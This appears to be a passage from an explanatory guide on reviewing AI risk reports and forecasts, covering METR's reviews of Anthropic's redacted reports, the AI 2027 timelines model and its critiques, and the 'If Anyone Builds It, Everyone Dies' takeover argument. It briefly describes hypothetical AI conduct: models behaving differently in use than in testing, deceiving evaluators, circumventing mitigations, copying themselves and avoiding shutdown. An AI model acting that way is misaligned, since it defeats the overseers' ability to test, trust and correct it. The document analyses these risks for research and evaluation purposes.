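The summary of the Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". It omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

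### What redaction does to a reader

If a company redacts the evidence behind a public argument, readers can't check that evidence themselves and have to rely on someone who saw it. How much this matters depends on what the company removed. METR's reviews cover both mild and severe cases.

In March METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria: their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text mattered to any disagreement METR had with the report. Anthropic made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic's interests without helping the public much, though it saw a case for releasing part of one. The hidden text had little influence on METR's conclusions, so readers could still follow most of the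 argument.

In November the redactions mattered much more. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it was confidential and could have helped other developers move faster. METR could name the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but couldn't reveal the contents. It also wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

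Bot Mutiny reports METR's disclosure that it took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models for its analysis. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about that split.

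Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review in both March and October. It did not, and it redacted nothing in October, but readers who see only published reviews cannot tell whether it would have blocked or redacted a very damaging one.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up their research. This is a serious argument, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk the report is about.

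In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. METR has to work out the rules while it examines the evidence, whereas a financial auditor can check private accounts against public rules.

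If a second organization had the same access, readers could compare two independent judgments of the hidden evidence. Until then, a reviewer should mark any claim that depends on redacted evidence as resting on testimony, and note whether an outsider saw the evidence and found that it mattered. The reviewer should also ask whether the public version leaves out any doubts, because the two versions of the "factor of 2" sentence differed in confidence as well as detail.

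### The case for these reports

Mowshowitz was skeptical when Anthropic began publishing risk reports, but after reading the August edition, he wrote that he had been wrong. Almost all of its 186 pages were new to him, and they included some alarming information that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose. He learned, for example, that Anthropic was using a model more capable than any it had released. The mistakes described in the report were no worse than he would have expected, but he had not expected the company to admit to all of them.

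He changed his mind about the value of publishing the reports, but he still rejected several of the August report's claims, including the one about threat modeling. He could do so in detail because Anthropic had numbered its claims and given its reasons. METR could also notice in March that a claim the argument depended on had disappeared, because Anthropic had written it down the year before. Neither he nor METR could have made these criticisms of a developer that published only a rating.

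Mowshowitz also worried about changes to the thresholds, two of which Anthropic reworded in August. He thought the new wording for automated research was acceptable but harder to parse. For novel biological weapons, the new threshold depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons, especially when a model is about to cross it. A reviewer should therefore compare the definitions in successive reports as well as the ratings, since moving a threshold can keep a model below it.

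He acknowledged that his favorable view of the August report relied on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

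## Reviewing a forecast or an argument for catastrophe

Five days after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace, a group of forecasters used it to predict that AI would probably replace human AI researchers in 2027. A reviewer can't compare such a forecast with the outcome until the date arrives, but can check whether each caveat widened the range of dates, changed the headline or did neither. The same check works for arguments without dates.

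### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the model behind the first step, estimating when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

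One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons. At the time, the best model could complete 80% of tasks that take a skilled human 15 minutes. They guessed that this length would double every 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that it was between 2.5 and 9 months. They also guessed how long it would have to become. Lifland's median was 10 years of human work and Jurkovic's was six weeks. The method then allows for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

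The other method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work. For example, Lifland allowed six months for AI to learn to work without ready-made feedback, with a range from less than one month to 45 months.

Lifland's median was 2027 by the time-horizon method and 2028 by the gaps method. After they adjusted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. A group of professional forecasters said 2033. The summary highlights that every model-based forecast had 2027 as one of the most likely years. That was accurate, since the most likely year can come well before the median when the remaining probability is spread over decades, but it describes the models before the adjustment, as does the year in the scenario's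 title.

| Caveat | Effect on the forecast | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Few data points support the recent fast doubling | Widened the range | METR measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026, faster than the median guess |
| Growth may or may not speed up at longer horizons | Widened the range, by splitting the probability among three curves | Still disputed |
| Nobody knows what time horizon a superhuman coder needs | Widened the range, from one month to 1,200 years in Lifland's case | The forecasters now doubt that any finite horizon would be enough |
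| Most of the gaps are rough guesses | Widened the range | METR still finds models weaker at judgment than at coding |
| No catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or supply disruption | Left the models alone, but wider influences entered the overall forecast | The November 2026 forecast still assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The forecast relies heavily on intuition (added in December 2025) | Neither | A blanket caveat, so no finding could settle it |

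Most of these caveats had some effect on the analysis, which is not true of the caveats in many risk reports, but none changed the year in the title.

### The curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a critique almost as long as the forecast. Its main target was the "superexponential" curve, to which Lifland gave 45% of the probability and Jurkovic 40%. On this curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total:

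4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite about 45 months after March 2025, even if AI never speeds up research. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula. When someone reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

The forecasters replied that a model with such a short horizon would also have a slower doubling time, because doublings get easier as models improve, not as years pass. That answers the nanosecond example. But the curve also weakens one of the forecast's own caveats, as a reviewer can see by calculating how long it takes to reach each required horizon (counting 2,000 working hours to a year and leaving out any speed-up from AI):

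| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years of work (Lifland's upper end) | 104 months | 41 months |

The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic changes the forecast by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by eight months on the faster curve. Lifland's very wide range for the required horizon could hardly delay the result in almost half of his simulations, so it is less cautious than it looks.

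The evidence for the curve was thin. Lifland and Jurkovic cited the recent speed-up, which rested on few data points, and their impression that for humans the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. The physicist fitted two different curves to METR's data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit, but defended theirs by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its horizon. That is a reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has begun or that 10% is the right rate.

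The critique also faulted a robustness check in which Lifland and Jurkovic found that changing the highest possible RE-Bench score made little difference. They had tried only values around 2.0, all above the 1.5 that counted as matching the best humans. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. They later added "within this range" to the claim. In any case, the simulation drew the date for reaching 1.5 from ranges the forecasters had chosen, not from the fitted RE-Bench curve.

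Finally, the code had a bug. In one worked example, AI was meant to multiply the speed of research by 1.87 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code would have multiplied it by 3.06. Fixing this moved the median about nine months later. No caveat had covered the bug, and readers could find it only because the forecasters had published their code.

### Revisions in both directions

The forecasters paid the physicist $500 and accepted several corrections but rejected most of the critique. Those corrections, together with changes prompted by another reader, moved Lifland's median on the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters still called 2027 a serious possibility, which is a fair description of a 30% chance, but someone who had relied on better-than-even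 odds would have had reason to revise their plans.

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced their model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the superhuman coder at December 2031 with Lifland's median settings, five years later than the faster curve in the old model. Roughly two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. The old estimate was higher partly because the old model had assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find. The forecasters wrote that they had not realized they were assuming this. Better modeling of this kind changed their views more than new evidence did.

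Lifland had allowed for mistakes of this kind. In April he set his overall median two years later than the gaps model's, largely to account for unknown errors, and by December he thought the later date looked more accurate. So a general caveat can be useful when the author attaches a number to it.

Some news reports then treated the new dates as a retreat. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the forecasters responded in January 2026 that they had never been confident of 2027. Their published ranges support this, although the title *AI 2027* made the mistake easy to make.

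In 2026 the evidence again pointed towards earlier dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a somewhat easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Adding these methods was a better response than adding another caveat, because it made the forecast depend less on the doubtful assumption.

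Before METR's estimate, even Kokotajlo, who expected an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After the estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

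They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

The forecasters caution in the update that their modeling may contain errors, but think these are "very unlikely" to undermine the main conclusions. A reviewer should question that judgment. If a model gave less than a 4% chance to what happened, the model may be wrong, and filtering its futures doesn't remove its faults. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. The forecasters could also report what their filtered model predicts at the low end of METR's range, where the overall speed-up is 1.3 and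 AI's own contribution would be only about 1.24. The methods agree fairly well, but several of them rely on recent data from one company, much of which METR could not publish.

One of the supporting forecasts also drops its condition mid-sentence. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own development without more computing power, but the conclusion after "so", that the automated researcher arrives in 2027, omits that condition. Cotra (2026) handled a similar extrapolation better in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Its subtitle predicts superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", so anyone who quotes it also quotes the condition.

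The year 2027 may turn out to be right, but the April 2025 argument for it is still flawed, because a bug and an unnoticed assumption both made the date earlier.

### How a time horizon loses its caveats

The AI 2027 model started from METR's measurements, which came with caveats. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. The human is more like a new contractor than an employee who knows the project. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job.

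The figures are also imprecise. In January, METR (2026) warned that its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, noted that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. In March, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternative ways of fitting the curve could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. The AI 2027 model used the 80% horizon, entered as exactly 15 minutes.

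A tenfold increase in task length can add a little difficulty or a lot. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Anyone who extends a straight line through AI time horizons assumes that future tenfold increases will add about as much difficulty as past ones.

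METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the horizon estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested. It would make long tasks look shorter than they should, and progress look slower.

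Summaries leave out most of these qualifications. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The story noted that METR's graph assesses software development, but it presented a doubling in the length of tasks as a doubling in quality. As with the medical abstracts, people who read only the short version can easily miss the caveats. Forecasters read the caveats and still extrapolated far beyond the data. METR's page says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its older tasks, while Lifland's median requirement is 10 working years, or 20,000 hours.

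In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure how much the missing caveats matter by comparing horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, both ratios were above 110.

METR had warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, so some gap was expected. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But Naam also found that the gap was growing. If it keeps growing, no fixed delay will correct the extrapolation, because ability at real work is improving more slowly than the benchmark trend.

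*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) addressed some of these limits in November by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. It measured horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes this kind of judgment, so any forecast of fully automated research depends on models having it.

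### An argument that everyone will die

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a conditional claim. Its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training and cannot specify or read the aims that result.
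2. These aims will differ from the intended ones. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, and got people who use contraception.
3. A superintelligence with such aims would have no reason to keep humans alive, and would win any conflict with them.
4. Developers can't learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure would also be the last.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know when or how superintelligence would kill everyone. They describe one possible takeover and say that real events would go differently. The claim in the title doesn't depend on the date or the method. The date matters more for their proposal to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide, because how much the world would give up depends on how early the halt begins.

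The argument depends on the fourth premise. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this premise requires a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which the book does not defend. The philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar objection and doubted the comparison with evolution, because developers can observe a model and correct it in ways that evolution could not. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, replied to Collier that even if progress is slow, there is a first moment when AIs could win, and methods that worked before then might fail afterward.

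That is a fair defense of the possibility, but it doesn't show how likely the methods are to fail. On the scale used for safety cases, it is a level 1 answer, an argument without data, yet the title expresses near certainty. A reader who doubts the fourth premise needs a separate estimate of the risk if it is false, just as a reviewer of a safety claim does. The doubt may also change the reader's conclusion without changing their decision, since someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 20% has rejected the title's claim but might still support a halt.

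Barrett and colleagues chose this argument in August 2026 to stress-test their method of making understanding explicit, because the uncertainty and the stakes are both so high. They found that the argument still has to be tied to facts, but in a different way. Nobody can measure a superintelligence the way a company can measure a coding agent it is thinking of using, so the evidence has to support structural and theoretical arguments instead.

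They also look for "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the purpose. The comparison with evolution, for example, may be close enough to show that training can miss its target, but not that it will miss badly enough to kill everyone. The trial tested the method, and its findings do not settle whether the book is right.

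### An argument that change will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. New models may arrive quickly, they argue, but people need time to build useful products from them, and organizations need longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Meanwhile, they think people can keep control through familiar means such as monitoring and audits.

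"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly excludes military AI from its analysis because military AI has its own dynamics, but the title doesn't reflect that limit. Anyone who cites the essay for the claim that humans will stay in control should add "outside the military", since competition between armed forces could make both caution and slow adoption harder to sustain.

The essay's argument depends on the assumption that slow adoption also limits how fast AI becomes dangerous. The AI Futures Project replied that an AI company can put its own models to work on research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. METR's estimate for Anthropic supports this reply. Naam's comparison and the results on judgment tasks support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that benchmarks overstate usefulness. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that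 models fell short on them. Narayanan and Kapoor, like the forecasters, should say what speed-up inside AI companies would change their minds.

Later in 2025, writers from both camps agreed in a joint article that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached strong general ability, and that AI with such ability would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within a few years. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI of that kind is coming soon, which both sides accept as a crux.

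### Measuring a crux

Naming a crux doesn't show how much of a disagreement it explains. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI risk and others skeptical of it. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptical group's was 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

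They measured each question with conditional forecasts, which are estimates of the risk for each possible answer. In this invented example, the question is whether an independent evaluator will find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown:

| | Worried forecaster | Skeptical forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 40% | 10% | |
| Risk if yes | 26% | 1% | 25 points |
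| Risk if no | 16% | 0% | 16 points |
| Risk now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |

If the chance of a yes is 25%, the average of the two estimates, the expected gap after the question is settled is 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 16, or about 18.3 points. Settling the question would therefore close only about 8% of the disagreement, even though the answer can matter a great deal to each forecaster. A yes would widen the gap, because both forecasters would raise their estimates but the worried one would raise them further.

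The real results were similar. One of the best questions, about an evaluator's finding of this kind, was expected to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Weeks of discussion had not brought the groups much closer either. They agreed more about the next thousand years, over which the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity.

A single forecaster can use the same technique. In December 2025 Kokotajlo reported that changing only the faster-than-exponential curve to an exponential one moved the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. An exponential with the faster doubling time seen since 2024 gave 2030. Readers who reject the original curve can use these figures to adjust the forecast. The date depends heavily on the curve's shape. In the model used at that time, changing only the setting for how quickly doublings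 get easier could move the date anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

The institute has since checked some forecasts from its 2022 tournament against events. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But forecasters who did well on such near-term questions were neither noticeably more nor noticeably less worried about catastrophe than those who did badly, so near-term accuracy did not help identify whose view of 2100 to trust. Forecasters who want early results to count for or against their long-term view therefore need to state beforehand, as a conditional forecast, how each result would change it.

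## Scoring what was flagged and left open

Once a reviewer has rated each assumption separately, an overall score makes it easy to compare how much two risk reports leave unanswered, or to see whether a new edition is better than the last. But authors can also write to raise their score, so giving marks for stating an assumption will tend to produce more statements and not necessarily more evidence.

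### Marks for stating an assumption

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. These frameworks are the companies' policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. The researchers marked each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that matched the best mark on every criterion would have scored 54%.

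One criterion covers the assumptions behind a company's "assurance processes", which are ways of showing that a model won't cause harm even if it has dangerous capabilities. For full marks, a company must both name its key technical assumptions (for example, that the model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches its answers) and justify them by reporting stress tests, with confidence levels.

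In practice, a vague statement was enough for half marks. Google DeepMind received the 50% mentioned at the start of this reference, the best result of the 12. To justify the mark, the researchers quoted a passage where DeepMind lists factors that a safety case could consider, including the "likelihood and consequences of our mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". DeepMind doesn't state there what would have to be true for circumvention to be unlikely, or offer any evidence, and the researchers advised it to add both. The passage would barely reach level 0 of the five levels of answer for safety cases, because it names no particular assumption.

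Meta was more specific, writing that a capability such as deception might make its test results unreliable, which is close to the doubt about A2. It received only 25% because the researchers also wanted it to state the assumptions behind its mitigations. Anthropic received 10% for promising to set out its "overall reasoning" in a future document, which would presumably include its assumptions. None of these three marks depended on evidence that an assumption was true.

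The criterion also makes up only 0.75% of the total score. If DeepMind had stated and tested every assumption, its overall score of 20% would have risen by less than half a percentage point.

A criterion about elicitation, which has twice the weight, works better. It requires a company to justify its belief that its testers' efforts match a real attacker's, which is the question behind A1. Amazon promised "maximal capability evaluations" but didn't explain how it would run them or why they would be enough, and received 25%. A bare statement earned little here, probably because the criterion describes what a justification would look like.

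The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that they check whether a company has committed to a process, not whether the process is good. A company could set a danger threshold far too high and still score well. A framework also describes what a company intends to do, whereas a risk report describes what it concluded. For risk reports, STREAM measures how fully a developer reported its tests, and only METR's ratings address whether the evidence supports the claim.

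### Pedigree scores

Environmental scientists have a scoring method that gives authors no credit for candor. It comes from NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced in 1990 as a system for describing uncertain numbers. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the margin of error, assessment is an expert's judgment of how reliable the number is, and pedigree is a rating of how people arrived at it.

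In the original pedigree matrix for research, experts score a figure from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria. For data, a review scores 4 and an expert's guess scores 0. For consensus among colleagues, 4 means that "all but cranks" agree. A figure with a narrow margin of error can therefore still score poorly. *Towards a Synthesis* recommends using the method to direct research towards the parameters and assumptions most likely to cause problems.

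Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, adapted the matrix to rate how much room an assumption leaves for the analyst's own preferences, which they call "value-ladenness". Experts score each assumption 0, 1 or 2 on six criteria. The last column applies the matrix to A2 in the fictional risk report, with invented scores.

| Criterion | Scores 2 if | Scores 0 if | A2 |
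|---|---|---|---|
| Practical limits | Time, money and data hardly affected the choice | The analyst would otherwise have assumed something totally different | 0 |
| Plausibility | The assumption is plausible | It is fictive or speculative | 1 |
| Choice space | There were hardly any alternatives | There were many | 1 |
| Agreement among peers | Many would have assumed the same | Few would have | 1 |
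| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would have assumed the same | Few would have | 0 |
| Analyst's views and interests | They hardly matter to the choice | The choice is sensitive to them | 0 |

The average for A2 is 0.5. Experts separately rate the assumption's influence on the results, again from 2 (only a local effect) to 0 (it largely determines the final result). They plot the two ratings against each other. An assumption that scores low on both, as A2 would, falls in a corner of the diagram called the "danger zone".

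Kloprogge and colleagues tried this on two figures in a Dutch government agency's environmental outlook for 2000 to 2030. They listed 24 assumptions behind the estimate of deaths and emergency hospital admissions due to ozone. Experts at a workshop chose four as the most important, and all four proved to be weak links. Two of these were that the background level of ozone would stay constant and that the worst present weather conditions would also be the worst in future. For a figure on the length of the growing season, the experts chose seven of 23 assumptions, and four of the seven were weak links. The analysts could then replace a weak assumption, calculate how much the result changed without it, or at least warn readers about it.

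*A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments* (Kloprogge, Van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2011), the journal article presenting the method, also recommends it to outside reviewers. It suits them because an assumption gets the same rating whether an author flagged it or a reviewer found it.

Averaging the six criteria can hide a serious problem. An assumption that is pure speculation but scores 2 on everything else averages 1.67, which looks safe. This could easily happen with AI, where most experts may share an assumption that nobody has tested. The criterion about the analyst's interests is the most worth borrowing. A developer that assumes its tests were good enough can release its model sooner, so reviewers should look harder at assumptions that benefit whoever makes them.

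The matrix also doesn't account for what the authors did about a doubt. A developer that had bounded the effect of A3 would get the same plausibility score as one that had only mentioned it.

### A worked score

The score in this example combines how much the conclusion depends on an assumption with how well the developer has answered the doubt about it. The score is only an illustration, and nobody has tested whether documents that score well turn out to be right more often.

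The reviewer first rates dependence from 0 to 3:

- 0: if the assumption failed, nothing important would change.
- 1: a supporting claim would change, but the published conclusion would stand.
- 2: the conclusion would be false, but the decision would be the same.
- 3: the decision would change.

The answer is the level from 0 to 4 that the developer reached, from only mentioning the doubt to making the assumption unnecessary. The open part of each assumption is then:

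open part = dependence × (4 − answer) / 4

Suppose that for A1, the developer argues that its testers tried as hard as a real attacker would, but gives no data. It only mentions the doubt about A2. For A3, it has shown that a failure would raise the yearly risk to no more than 1 in 700, which would make the published figure wrong but wouldn't change the decision. For A4, better tools would raise a few test scores but wouldn't raise the risk above the published figure, and the developer has since limited its claim to the tools available at release.

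| Assumption | Dependence | Answer | Open part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the tests drew out the model's full ability | 3 | 1 | 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 |
| A2: the model behaves in use as it did in tests | 3 | 0 | 3 × 4/4 = 3 |
| A3: the test tasks resemble real ones | 2 | 2 | 2 × 2/4 = 1 |
| A4: users will not gain much better tools within the year | 1 | 4 | 1 × 0/4 = 0 |
| Total | 9 | | 6.25 |

The report scores 6.25 out of a possible 9, the same as if the developer had mentioned all four doubts and done nothing more about them.

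A reviewer should always report the worst item beside the total, in this case "6.25 out of 9; worst item A2, at 3 out of 3". If the developer studied A1 thoroughly enough to make that assumption unnecessary, the total would fall to 4, but the doubt about A2 could still overturn the release decision on its own. Reports with the same total can also call for different decisions. A report with one unanswered doubt like A2 scores 3 and should stop a release, while a report with six minor doubts that the developer has half answered also scores 3 (6 × 1 × 2/4) but should not stop one.

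Percentages are even easier to improve without doing any work. In the fictional report, 69% of the possible score is open. If the developer added ten trivial assumptions, each with a dependence of 1 and a complete answer, the total would still be 6.25, but the maximum would rise to 19 and the share would drop to 33%.

The formula treats its ratings as measurements, which they aren't. In the earlier calculations, a failure of A2 added more than 100 times as much risk as a failure of A3, yet A2 and A3 have dependence ratings of 3 and 2. The score also leaves out how likely each assumption is to fail. A reviewer who has even rough probabilities should use them, and use the score only for assumptions whose probability of failure nobody can estimate.

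The even spacing of the levels is another arbitrary choice. The developer could cut A2's open part from 3 to 2.25 by adding one sentence of argument and no evidence. A stricter reviewer might give the five levels credit of 0, 10%, 50%, 80% and 100%. The total would then be 6.7, and the added sentence would lower it by only 0.3. If a comparison between two reports depends on the reviewer's choice of spacing, there is no real difference between them.

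### When hiding an assumption pays

If reviewers score only flagged assumptions, a report that flags nothing gets the best score. The fictional developer could cut its total from 6.25 to 3.25 by deleting its sentence about A2, without changing the model or the tests. SaferAI's rubric has the opposite bias, because a company that is silent about its assumptions gets 0%, while a vague acknowledgment can get 50%.

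Reviewers can correct this by searching for hidden assumptions as well, and charging more for those than for flagged ones. How much more depends on how often they find them. Let p be the chance that they find a given hidden assumption, c the cost of flagging it and h the cost if they find it hidden. A developer that cares only about its score will hide the assumption whenever

p × h < c

so h has to be greater than c / p. If reviewers find half of all hidden assumptions, a hidden one must cost more than twice as much as a flagged one. A2 costs 3 when flagged, so it must cost more than 6 when hidden. If it cost only 5, hiding it would cost the developer 2.5 on average, and the developer would do better to keep quiet. Reviewers who find one hidden assumption in five would have to charge more than five times as much.

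These figures are minimums, because the penalty must also outweigh the other benefits of hiding a weakness, such as fewer awkward questions from journalists and customers.

Nobody knows p for a real review, but it can be estimated. One way is to plant hidden assumptions in a practice document, as researchers have done with errors in scientific papers, and count how many the reviewers find. Another is to have two people search the same document separately. Suppose the first finds eight hidden assumptions and the second finds six, with four on both lists. The first found four of the second's six (67%), and the second found four of the first's eight (50%). If their searches were independent, together they would miss 1/3 × 1/2 of the hidden assumptions, or about 17%, and find 83%. The true rate is probably lower, because both people will tend to notice the obvious ones.

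The penalty will also fall on authors who did nothing dishonest. AI 2027, for example, overlooked an assumption in its own model. A reviewer can rarely tell an oversight from a deliberate omission. Penalizing both gives authors a reason to look for their own hidden assumptions, but it would be a mistake to treat the penalty as an accusation of dishonesty.

Authors who report their own omissions should receive only the lower penalty. If a developer faced the full penalty for a correction like the one Anthropic made about its contractors' platforms, it would have a good reason to say nothing. The lower penalty should apply only if the developer comes forward before a reviewer asks, since otherwise it could wait until someone was about to find the problem.

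Reviewers can also be wrong. An assumption that looks necessary from outside may not be, perhaps because the developer has a second argument that doesn't need it. METR withdrew two significant issues after Anthropic replied to its draft in March. A developer should have the same chance to reply before anyone penalizes its score.

### Do reviewers agree?

Small disagreements between reviewers can change the score a lot. If a second reviewer's ratings of the fictional report were all within one level of the first's, the second total could still be anything from 2.75 to 8.75. A one-point gap between two companies' reports would mean very little unless reviewers agree closely.

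There isn't much evidence that people scoring separately would agree. SaferAI had one researcher score the frameworks on three of its four main dimensions and another score them on the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This makes the published scores more consistent, but readers can't tell from them how closely four people working alone would have agreed. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of one of the companies, G42, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons and the relevant quotations for all 780 marks, so readers can at least check the marks themselves.

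Organizations can score the same company differently even if each one's raters are consistent. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. SaferAI explains that it scored only the frameworks, while other assessments also count things like safety research and model cards. That is a reasonable explanation, but which company seems to be doing better still depends on which ranking a reader sees.

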